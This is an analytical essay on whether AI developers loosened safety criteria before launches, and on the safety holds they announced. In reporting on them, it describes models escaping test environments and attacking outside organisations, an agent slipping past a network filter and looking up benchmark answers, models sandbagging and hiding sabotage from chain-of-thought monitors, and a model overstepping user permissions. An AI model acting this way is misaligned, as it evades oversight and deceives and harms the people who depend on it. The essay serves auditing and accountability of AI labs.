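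The day after the launch, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt welcomed the new safeguards but accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements" (Greenblatt 2025, *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*). Anthropic called the edit a minor revision and argued in its changelog that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which does not warrant protection against such insiders. But an employee who stole the weights and posted them online would create that same danger, so the argument works only if an employee who steals the weights is unlikely to publish them.

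The edit also changed what Anthropic had to prove, but not necessarily what it did. Its non-binding plans from October 2024 included simulating insider attacks and requiring several people to authorise access to the weights. Anthropic may have carried out all of these plans. It had also started preparing for ASL-3 before any model needed it.

Anthropic revised its policy three times in the 611 days between the first version and the launch of Claude Opus 4, and the launch came within eight days after one of those revisions. If the launch date had nothing to do with the revisions, the chance of this was about 4% (3 × 8 ÷ 611), so the two events were probably connected. A deadline could explain the connection. But Claude Opus 4 was also the first model to need ASL-3, so staff would have read the ASL-3 rules more closely and might have found wording that they honestly thought was wrong.

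No public document shows that Anthropic failed the condition as previously worded, or that it would have delayed the model without the edit. Both would have to be established to show that the launch caused the edit. Of the written changes in the table, this one still most resembles a criterion relaxed for a date, because it eased a condition that the next model was about to need. The policy also allowed Anthropic to keep the old wording and adopt interim measures, provided they gave the same assurance, which would have left a clearer record of any shortfall. However, a policy change needed the board's approval, unlike interim measures.

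### A safeguard that OpenAI read as not applying

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first model to be rated High in cybersecurity. Safety experts said at the time that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards this rating requires. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are required only when cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy. Nolan (2026) recounts the dispute in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*.

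The text supports both sides. In OpenAI's table of dangers and safeguards, the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no mention of autonomy. This favours the critics. But a separate table requires a misalignment report for a model with long-range autonomy if it is also rated High. That rule would add little for cyber models if a High rating were enough by itself, so OpenAI's reading is defensible.

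It is also the less demanding reading. OpenAI's practice is to treat a model as High when it cannot rule that level out, but here it set a safeguard aside because the model had not *demonstrated* autonomy, which is a much easier standard for a developer to meet. No published evidence shows when OpenAI settled on this interpretation or whether the release date influenced it.

The question came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog, told Nolan that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools, and then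 extended it. This was a gap in the kind of protection disputed in February, although we can't tell from this whether a stricter reading then would have closed it.

Even then, the wording was open to interpretation. Several experts thought the attack put the models at the Critical level, which would have required OpenAI to halt development. Johnson agreed but noted that the definition includes finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws used in the attack might not qualify.

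### The end of the unconditional pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that it had the required safeguards. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In exchange, the new version introduced public safety goals and regular reports on the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models.

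Anthropic argued that a pause by one company helps little if others carry on, and that some of the old requirements had proved unworkable. It had already made the first argument in the 2025 footnote on rivals, reasoning that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It had recent experience to support the second. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The newsletter article *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review* also lists this difficulty among the outcomes of the old policy.

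The argument that one company's pause would achieve little has some merit. If four developers run similar models with similar risks, a pause by one removes at most a quarter of the total risk, and less if its customers move to the other three, unless the others also pause. But a quarter of a catastrophic risk is still large, and any of the four could use the same argument to justify continuing.

The new condition also makes the pledge much weaker than it looks, because the pledge now applies mainly when a company is far enough ahead to lose the least by pausing. Amodei has said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company in that position will seldom have a lead significant enough to require a pause.

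If nobody can measure a threshold, that is a good reason to rewrite it, but not obviously a reason to give up the pause. Crossing the researcher threshold would not have forced a pause, since it required only a written argument about misalignment and ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already adopted. The next threshold, for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress, required protection against theft by states, which a private company may be unable to achieve alone. Anthropic therefore dropped the pledge before reaching the level at which it could have caused a long halt. This timing is consistent with Anthropic recognising that the promise was unrealistic, but also with it avoiding a promise that would soon become burdensome.

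Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. A year earlier, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology had made a more general criticism when discussing OpenAI. She told Goldman and Kahn it would be troubling if companies gave risks less priority "just as AI systems seem to be inching up on" them.

In April 2026, Anthropic responded to readers' questions with version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which clarifies that the company can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It later chose to delay training. However, being free to pause doesn't restrict what the company may do, and it gives outsiders no commitment to check. Version 3.2 did add some control from outside management by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

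I find no sign of a launch deadline in this case. Anthropic made the change in response to a competitive situation that had lasted for months and that it expected to continue.

### Drift, deadlines and the comparison with Challenger

Deadline pressure and competitive pressure should affect safety standards differently. If a deadline is the cause, standards should slip just before a launch and recover afterwards, and postponing the launch should help. Competition has no end date, so standards that slip because of it tend to stay low, and postponing a launch helps only if the company uses the time for safety work.

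OpenAI's shortened safety testing seems to have begun as a response to a deadline and become a lasting practice. A member of the testing team told the Washington Post that after GPT-4o, staff had said, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI said it had committed to allocating more time in future. Eleven months later, testers reportedly had days to evaluate o3. Whether that broke the commitment depends on how good the automated tests were.

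Anthropic's first safety policy required a round of tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late because staff were improving the tests, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Formally, this relaxed a criterion, since the company missed a condition and then eased it. But it disclosed the miss, and it accepted the delay to protect the quality of the tests. The drawback of the longer interval is that a model's abilities can grow for longer before anyone tests them thoroughly.

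Some critics compare AI laboratories with NASA before Challenger. The comparison works best when criteria loosen gradually after each apparent success. NASA's managers accepted a little damage to the O-rings, saw the Shuttle return safely, and accepted more. An AI developer that tests for a week and sees no disaster may likewise conclude that a week is enough. It would have even less reason to than NASA did, because the Shuttle flew with the same joint design each time, whereas every new AI model differs from the last and is usually more capable. The safe release of GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence that o3 is safe to release.

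The comparison with the Challenger launch is weaker on the burden of proof. Thiokol's engineers had to show that a launch was unsafe. OpenAI and Anthropic say they will assume a model is dangerous if they can't show otherwise, and Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that the burden can still shift on individual safeguards.

The seven cases here also have no known equivalent of the teleconference on the eve of the Challenger launch. Boisjoly had photographs of damaged seals and a specific recommendation, which managers overruled. In the AI cases, the public record contains complaints about hurried work and disagreements over wording, but no failed test that executives are known to have overruled. Executives may never have overruled one, or nobody outside the companies may have seen the records.

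Unlike NASA after Challenger's launch, an AI developer can still restrict a model after release if the model runs on its own servers. But the developer would bear less of the harm from a failure than NASA did.

### Records that could settle the disputed cases

For the insider edit, an investigator would want to know who proposed it, when, and whether anyone had already assessed Anthropic's security under the old wording. Greenblatt's charge would be considerably weaker if the proposal dated from January, and stronger if there had been a failed assessment in early May. For GPT-4o, the investigator would want the test plan from before OpenAI fixed the launch date, to see whether staff left anything out or only worked faster. For GPT-5.3-Codex, they would want any memo from before the release that discusses whether the misalignment safeguard applied.

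None of these companies has published such records. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the Washington Post in 2024 that outsiders have "no meaningful assurances that internal policies are being faithfully followed".

Nobody has counted how often safeguards later failed in models tested for longer and shorter periods, and there are too few frontier releases for a comparison like the ones researchers made with drugs. The lack of a known catastrophe from GPT-4o, o3 or Claude Opus 4 is weak evidence about whether the relaxed conditions mattered, because even a model released with a serious weakness will usually not cause one.

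After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised a review with external advisers, overseen by its board's safety committee. That review concerned the incident, not the company's earlier release decisions. The Rogers Commission could question Thiokol's engineers and NASA's managers about the same telephone call and compare their answers. In the AI cases, the public has to weigh anonymous employees' accounts against those of company spokespeople.

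## Moving the date instead: AI releases and training that were held

AI developers have also delayed releases or training to keep a safety condition. The table lists nine holds for which a developer gave safety as the reason. Accounts of what the developers lost by waiting are mostly their own claims. Only one hold is known to have moved a launch date the developer had already announced.

| Hold | What was missing | Length | Cost claimed | What outsiders could check |
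| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Claude, 2022 | Time for safety work; no written condition | Summer 2022 to March 2023 | The lead in consumer AI | Little at the time |
| OpenAI's downloadable model, July 2025 | Further safety tests | No new date given | None stated | The announced date that slipped |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | A safe way to release a model that finds software flaws | February to June | A "significant chunk" of a lead of several months | The limited access, from April |
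| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Secure, monitored training environments | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | "Great cost", with no total | Nothing directly |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Safeguards for a Critical model | Unknown; 27 days from warning to release | Delays to research | The warning and the release, but not the original date |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | Network restrictions that worked | At most 11 days | None stated | Nothing directly |
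| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Staying within permission and reporting honestly | Open-ended | None stated | Only that the model stayed off the market |
| Anthropic's newest models, autumn 2026 | Better detection of misuse | Open-ended | "Costly delays", with no amount | Very little |
| Anthropic's next training run, November 2026 | Stronger security and alignment | At least six weeks | Six weeks of a lead of a few months | A mention in the October prospectus |

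### GPT-6 Astra, from the warning to the release

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and better protection for the weights. It also began monitoring Astra wherever the model could act through software tools. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

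OpenAI had already stopped some training for another reason, its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. It halted work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for good results, on its latest models intended for release. The pause covered some of Astra's training. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

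In mid-August, many Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave a figure only for monitoring, which takes about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. In one test on recent flaws in V8, a program that runs code inside web browsers, Astra had found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another, it built an attack that, when a browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. The same day, the company declared its safeguards sufficient for release but would not give a date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The rollout began two days later, with the advanced cyber functions limited at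 first to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

The safeguards had improved. In OpenAI's tests of cyberattack jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker with five tries would get past Astra's refusals 36% of the time, compared with 93% for Sol. The attacker would still have to evade separate filters and account monitoring. OpenAI also planted fake targets around very hard tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing the work. Astra never tried to attack them, while Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of tests.

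Monitoring was a weaker point. Some of OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage.

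That makes another of the company's results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Part of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitors missed. The tests with fake targets suggest that Astra's behaviour did improve, but they covered a much narrower range of situations.

### Whether OpenAI kept its rule for Critical models

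OpenAI's April 2025 framework required the company to halt development of Astra until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but did not define that standard.

The company kept the same threshold. The definition it applied to Astra in September matches the 2025 text, including the disputed phrase about flaws "of all severity levels".

OpenAI applied the halt selectively, pausing the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and letting other work continue. In its defence, the rule ends the halt once the company has *specified* its safeguards, and OpenAI listed new controls on the day of the warning. But on 18 August it said it had defined and begun to implement the security requirements over several weeks. If it was still defining them after 7 August, a strict reading of the rule would have stopped all work on Astra until the requirements were complete.

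The update that OpenAI had expected to make before any model reached Critical also came too late. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework eleven days after the warning. OpenAI had not committed to the update, but it would have let the company settle the Critical standard before a valuable model depended on it. Instead, staff worked out the requirements while Astra was on hold. These were stricter than the requirements for earlier models, but nobody can say whether they were weaker than what OpenAI would have chosen a year earlier, because it had not written any for Critical models then.

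Public release had a different condition, which required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI judged that Astra met it, partly because of staged release, and did not rely on its clause about less careful rivals. Limiting the most dangerous functions to selected testers did reduce risk, but the public still received a Critical model whose safety depended on its refusals and filters working. OpenAI did ease its development rule, by reading "halt" as "halt whatever falls short".

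### Safety cases before large training runs

A model can cause harm before it is reviewed for release, because it may use tools many thousands of times during reinforcement learning. OpenAI therefore prepares safety cases for large training runs as well as for releases. The safety case for a training run has to show that the model cannot do serious damage from inside the training environment.

In August, OpenAI described three layers of training safeguards: security measures that limit what the model can reach, alignment training that makes it less likely to try anything harmful, and monitoring that catches it if it does. Before restarting its largest run, the company trained and tested at a smaller scale to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

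One of these cases failed on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* describes a training task in which an agent had to use a stored copy of the web to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post. The search tool returned irrelevant results, so the agent wrote code to query other search engines, but this failed. It guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a public test of the ability to find obscure information, and searched the test's data for the answer. It also found a gap in the internet address filter and reached a public chatbot.

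The safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption, which can be a good reason to stop even if nobody was harmed. As an invented example, suppose network restrictions fail in 1 run out of 20 and monitoring misses 1 escape out of 10. If the two are independent, an unnoticed escape happens in 1 run out of 200. Once there is a known way past the restrictions, the figure is 1 in 10, twenty times as high.

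OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own systems to look for other gaps. It also decided not to continue training the model involved, although the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour.

This was stricter than NASA's response to the damaged O-rings. Writing an assumption down helps because everyone can see when it turns out to be false. Someone could still rewrite it to fit the incident, but only in a document that others can read.

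OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before then, teams of AI agents had tried to break out of their restricted environments, and OpenAI had fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and an outside project published a record of it. That record is evidence that OpenAI used the pause for real testing.

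But OpenAI alone judged that it had met its conditions for resuming. On 22 October, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in the company's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, which bears directly on the safety case's second assumption. OpenAI told the groups it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

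### GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of a conference

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI announced that it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain describes a trade-off between a model that lazily gives up whenever it meets an obstacle and one that never gives up but may go beyond what the user allowed. The new model was less lazy than its predecessors.

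Under a weighted score, that improvement could have offset the faults. OpenAI instead required the model to stay within its permissions, however hard it worked. The company published neither the pass mark nor the results, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed narrowly or badly, or whether an earlier model would have passed the same test.

The hold meant that OpenAI missed an obvious chance to launch the model the next day, when Sam Altman, its chief executive, gave the keynote at its annual conference for software developers. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* notes that AI executives were also due to meet President Trump in Washington that day, with their companies under pressure to answer for how people could abuse their products. The hold gave OpenAI a fresh example of restraint, which would help at that meeting. OpenAI also already had a new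 product to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier.

### Models that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic first held back a model before it had a safety policy to enforce. It finished training an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose to continue internal safety tests instead of releasing it. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but added that it was not clear-cut.

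Amodei had feared that releasing Claude would start an arms race and leave too little time to build AI systems safely. That reason no longer applied once ChatGPT had started the race, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. In NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*, Amodei says the delay probably gave the world a few extra months and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. The second claim is hard to test, since a company of about 50 people might not have matched ChatGPT's success even with an earlier launch.

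Claude Mythos had a more clearly dangerous ability. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model was too powerful to release to the general public. It had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to about 50 vetted organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

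Mint's *The Frankenstein problem is old hat* considers the suspicion that Anthropic withheld the model for publicity. Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise $30 billion at the time, and the announcement brought it a lot of attention. But withholding the model cost revenue, and Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos had escaped a test environment and posted details of how it had done so, which would be an odd choice for publicity. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi admitted to taking Anthropic's word, but argued that a false claim would have backfired because large technology and security firms were working with the model. That is a good reason to believe the danger was real, but weaker evidence that it delayed the release, since those firms could confirm what Mythos did but not when Anthropic would otherwise have sold it.

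In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders did not learn of the hold until April, so the evidence for the first two months is his own account. The blog Tech Trenches, which is critical of the company, reported in *Same Song, New Ticker* that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day the limited release was announced.

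Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had also put off the general release of some newer frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reached a higher standard. It had restricted one model's use inside the company while testing continued. In accounts by Scripps News (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and others, Amodei called the delays costly but gave no figure.

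Anthropic kept releasing products during the same period, launching Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* explains that the stricter standard was for more capable models, so these launches don't contradict the hold. But the models held back had no public launch date to miss, so the hold is limited evidence about resisting a deadline.

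### The training run that moved to January

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, an earlier stage of development than any of its release holds had affected. The company had raised its standards for protecting model weights and for alignment, and it moved the start from November to January to meet them, while smaller-scale research continued. Mathur reports that it was transferring more than 100 extra employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. It had also built tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

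Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The hold therefore depended on a condition instead of a fixed number of weeks, as a gate should. However, Anthropic did not publish a standard that others could use to judge whether the condition had been met.

The blog Tech Trenches makes the strongest objection to the claim. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. If the company would have started four weeks late anyway, because chips or data were not ready, a six-week safety delay would set it back only two weeks. The blog makes the same complaint about Anthropic's new rule against using a model for capability research in the first 14 days after training, because safety work is exempt and the company decides which work counts as safety.

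Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, answers part of the objection. It disclosed, among the risks to investors, that Anthropic had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to improve protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic therefore did not invent the delay after its listing. It also disclosed the delay before the planned starting month, so it could not simply have been relabelling a missed date. Even Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed in some way, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the prospectus can't show how ready the company would have been in November.

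Anthropic's share price does not help measure the cost of the delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Tech Trenches noted a rise of about 7% that morning and concluded that investors did not see the delay as a cost. But it also pointed out that funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a major index. The delay was also in the prospectus before trading began, so investors could already have taken it into account.

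A company can also benefit from publicising a sincere sacrifice. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, to push those rivals to adopt the same practices. The publicity therefore doesn't show that a hold was insincere, but the benefits to hiring and reputation should be subtracted from what the company says it gave up.

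### Delays that outsiders could see, and delays with other causes

OpenAI's postponement in July 2025 was much easier to check because the planned date was public. The company had said that it would release an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, the following week. Altman then announced a delay for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and said he did not know how long they would take. This was the model's second postponement, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. The safety reason was plausible because released weights can't be recalled, but OpenAI may also have had a reason it did not state.

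In 2024 several large models were not released as expected, for reasons unrelated to safety checks. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of the year and then removed the date from its website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays reports that the model had been delayed, that a version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, and that OpenAI's Orion was a smaller improvement over earlier models than the previous generation had been.

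Outsiders disagreed about what had happened. The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well, but that Anthropic preferred to use it to train a smaller model that was cheaper to run. The existing Opus model cost customers five times as much per word of output as the mid-sized one, so a developer might reasonably keep a good large model for internal use. None of these delays is evidence that a developer moved a date for safety reasons.

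When a developer doesn't release a model, outsiders can't tell whether the model was disappointing, expensive or dangerous, and the developer could present any of the three as a safety hold. To tell them apart, an outsider would need a record of the planned date made before the problem arose, the test results that led to the hold, and evidence that the model was otherwise ready to release or the computers ready to train. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the public has only a description of the test results.

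### Incidents, scrutiny or the gates themselves

Six of the nine holds in the table began less than five months after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. The other three were spread over the previous four years. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed between late July and mid-September that a model had broken into other organisations during tests. The clustering of holds suggests that incidents and public attention influenced the decisions. But models also became more capable over those months, so they would have reached more safety thresholds even without an incident.

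OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face attack. It believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, which means it had the protection but had not applied it to that research. The gap was exposed by the attack rather than by a safety gate.

For Astra, the written gate seems to have mattered more than the attack. Test results led to the warning of 7 August, and the framework linked a Critical rating to safeguards during development. OpenAI stressed that its tougher measures were not simply a reaction to the attack, but the attack probably still affected how strictly OpenAI applied the rule, since the company had just spent weeks tightening the same systems. In September, the incident and the gate both mattered, because the agent's escape would have been easier to dismiss as a harmless bug if the safety case had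 not depended on escape being impossible.

Public scrutiny can't explain Anthropic's earliest decision to hold back a model, because hardly anyone outside the company knew the model existed. Mythos also came before the summer's incidents, although Anthropic had other reasons for caution. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that the company's sacrifices were sincere but thinks that considerations the public couldn't see forced several of them.

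The November delay is the hardest to attribute. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it, and Anthropic's rewritten policy no longer required a pause unless the company had a significant lead. Anthropic seems to have held itself to a higher standard than its written policy required. The decision followed months of incidents across the industry and came during preparations for a share listing, and either could have influenced it. If the standard came from public pressure, it may weaken when attention fades. A useful test would be whether Anthropic starts training in January with its security work unfinished, but only the company would know.

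## Keeping the criteria fixed and checking that they were

A developer that wants to keep its release conditions fixed as a launch date approaches can reduce its incentive to loosen them, and can keep records that let someone else check whether it loosened them. Most of these measures have little track record in AI, so the case for them rests largely on how they would have changed decisions like those in earlier sections.

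### Freezing the criteria before the results

A developer freezes its criteria by writing them down before anyone has results for the new model, and then judging the model by that text. Staff can reinterpret a result or shorten a test without changing the pass mark, so the record should also include the version of each test, the number of attempts, the days set aside for testing, the model changes that void a result, and the name of whoever rules on unclear answers. In the invented case of a model that answered 7% of dangerous questions when the limit was 5%, reviewers threw out a third of the answers as too vague. A definition of "vague" written in advance would have given them much less discretion over which answers to discard.

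Freezing the criteria before testing prevents staff from loosening them later. Staff also have less reason to weaken any particular condition before testing, because they don't know which one the model will fail. But they can often guess, and a freeze doesn't stop them from writing a lenient condition from the start. In the six-condition example, the misuse filter holds only 60% of the time, so a team that expects trouble there may write that condition leniently.

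Some tests have to stay secret, because publishing them would help attackers or let the answers leak into training data. The developer can instead publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short string calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different string, so an auditor who later receives the file can recalculate the string and confirm that nobody has edited the criteria since the freeze.

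A frozen condition that turns out to be wrong can hold back a safe model. A developer can limit the delay to one release by allowing itself to tighten conditions at any time but loosen them only for the next model. Staff can then correct a bad condition when no launch depends on the correction.

### Delays, vetoes and unannounced dates

A developer can also make loosened criteria take effect only after a fixed delay, which removes most of the benefit of loosening them for a launch. Suppose the release dates in the six-condition example are two weeks apart. There is a 93% chance that all six conditions will hold on at least one of the next six dates, so a change that takes effect after 90 days would usually come too late to speed up the release. The delay works less well if fixing the underlying problem would take a year, because loosening the condition would still save nine months.

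A 60-day delay would have kept both of Anthropic's edits from taking effect before the launch of Claude Opus 4, since they came 52 and 8 days before it. The company would have had to meet the old conditions, use the interim measures its policy allowed, or wait. The objection is that a delay slows good changes as much as bad ones. A company could also repeal the delay, so the repeal would need the same waiting period.

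A veto helps if its holder does not lose by using it. That excludes the head of the product, and arguably anyone with much of their wealth in the company's shares. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the same principle for outside evaluators, who should not hold equity in the company they assess. However, someone far from the product knows less about it and needs longer to decide. The holder may also give up a formal veto under pressure, as Thiokol did within about half an hour on the night before the Challenger launch. A fixed term of office would help, as would requiring the holder to explain in writing why they withdrew an objection.

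Another measure is to announce no date, which widens the release window because outsiders cannot see the company miss a deadline. OpenAI did this on 1 September 2026, when it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient but would not say when it would release the model. Without a date, customers find it harder to plan, and outsiders lose the best evidence that a later delay was real. A developer could solve the second problem by giving its planned date to an outside evaluator in confidence. But withholding the date does not relieve the pressure of internal deadlines, and OpenAI's own leaders set the date that left little time to test GPT-4o.

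Staged release lets a company keep its date for a small group and delay the wider release until its conditions are met. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, recommends giving first access to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. Early access also builds demand for the full release, so pressure may simply move to the next step, and each step needs its own fixed conditions.

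### Standards that bind rivals too

None of these measures lowers the cost of waiting when a rival is about to launch, but a shared standard can, because the rival has to wait too. For the invented company that loses $20 million on each missed date, the risk of losing its lead accounts for $100 million of the $157 million cost of waiting. The table shows what changes if a shared standard removes that risk, if the company has to pay for all the expected harm instead of a tenth of it, or both.

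| Rules in force | Company's cost of waiting | Company's expected loss from loosening | What it gains by doing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | $157 million | $10 million | Loosening |
| Shared standard only | $57 million | $10 million | Loosening |
| Full liability only | $157 million | $100 million | Loosening |
| Both | $57 million | $100 million | Waiting |

In this example, a shared standard works only if the company also pays for the harm it causes. Other numbers would give other results, but the standard and liability affect different sides of the comparison, so neither replaces the other. The blogger thezvi agrees with Amodei on this point and calls liability a vital tool that "cannot do the job on its own".

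Rivals setting a shared standard may agree only on what the least careful of them will accept, and they still lose some ground to any developer that refuses to join or cheats. An agreement between rivals to hold back products can also look like a cartel under competition law. A legal requirement avoids that problem but takes longer to write and change.

### Auditing a single release

An auditor who arrives after a release can make four comparisons, each of which has an innocent explanation to rule out.

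| Comparison | Records needed | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria at the freeze and at the decision | Dated copies of both texts | Late changes mostly loosen | New evidence about the risk |
| Planned and actual testing days | Test plan and computing logs | Deep cuts to the tests most likely to fail | Faster tests |
| Waivers and retests | Every result, including failures | Many attempts and one published pass | Someone repaired a fault |
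| Scores on either side of a pass mark | Exact scores from many tests | Many narrow passes and few narrow failures | Engineers stopped work once the model passed |

For the first comparison, the auditor should compare the full texts, not the company's summary of the changes. Anthropic's summary, for example, did not mention that the company had dropped its ASL-4 promise. In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024, but the policy's changelog records the removal in March 2025. A log with one dated entry per condition would have made clear when the promise ended.

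The auditor should count only testing days spent on the version the company released, or on versions close enough to it under the frozen rules. Suppose a company planned 30 days of testing and testers worked for 24, but they received a substantially new version after day 18. Only the last six days count, so the released version received 20% of the planned testing, not 80%.

The count of retests should come from computing logs, since automated test runs normally leave a record there. A run with no reported result may be a failure that somebody left out. The auditor should count reinterpreted failures as well as waivers, and check that each waiver has a hazard analysis and an expiry date.

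When test scores bunch just on the passing side of a threshold, an auditor needs more data to find out why. Suppose a misuse filter passes if fewer than 5% of dangerous requests get through, and an auditor collects scores from many tests of such filters. Fourteen scores fall between 4.5% and 5%, and four between 5% and 5.5%. If a score in that range were equally likely to fall on either side of 5%, 14 or more of the 18 would be passes only about 1.5% of the time. But engineers who honestly improve each filter until it passes would produce the same pattern, much as diligent reviewers can produce a cluster of drug approvals just before a deadline. The auditor can test the filters again on new requests. A properly repaired filter should do about as well as before, while one that passed by luck or by tuning to the old requests will tend to do worse.

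### When nine of ten late changes loosen a condition

Suppose the first comparison turns up ten changes between the freeze and the decision, and nine of them loosen a condition. If loosening and tightening were equally likely and the changes were independent, the chance of nine or more would be:

(10 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁰ = 11 ÷ 1,024 = 1.1%

That is enough to justify asking for an explanation, but loosening and tightening may not be equally likely. People who know little when they write a policy may start with strict conditions and then tend to loosen them as evidence comes in, even without a deadline. If 70% of changes would loosen a condition without any deadline, at least nine out of ten would do so about 15% of the time.

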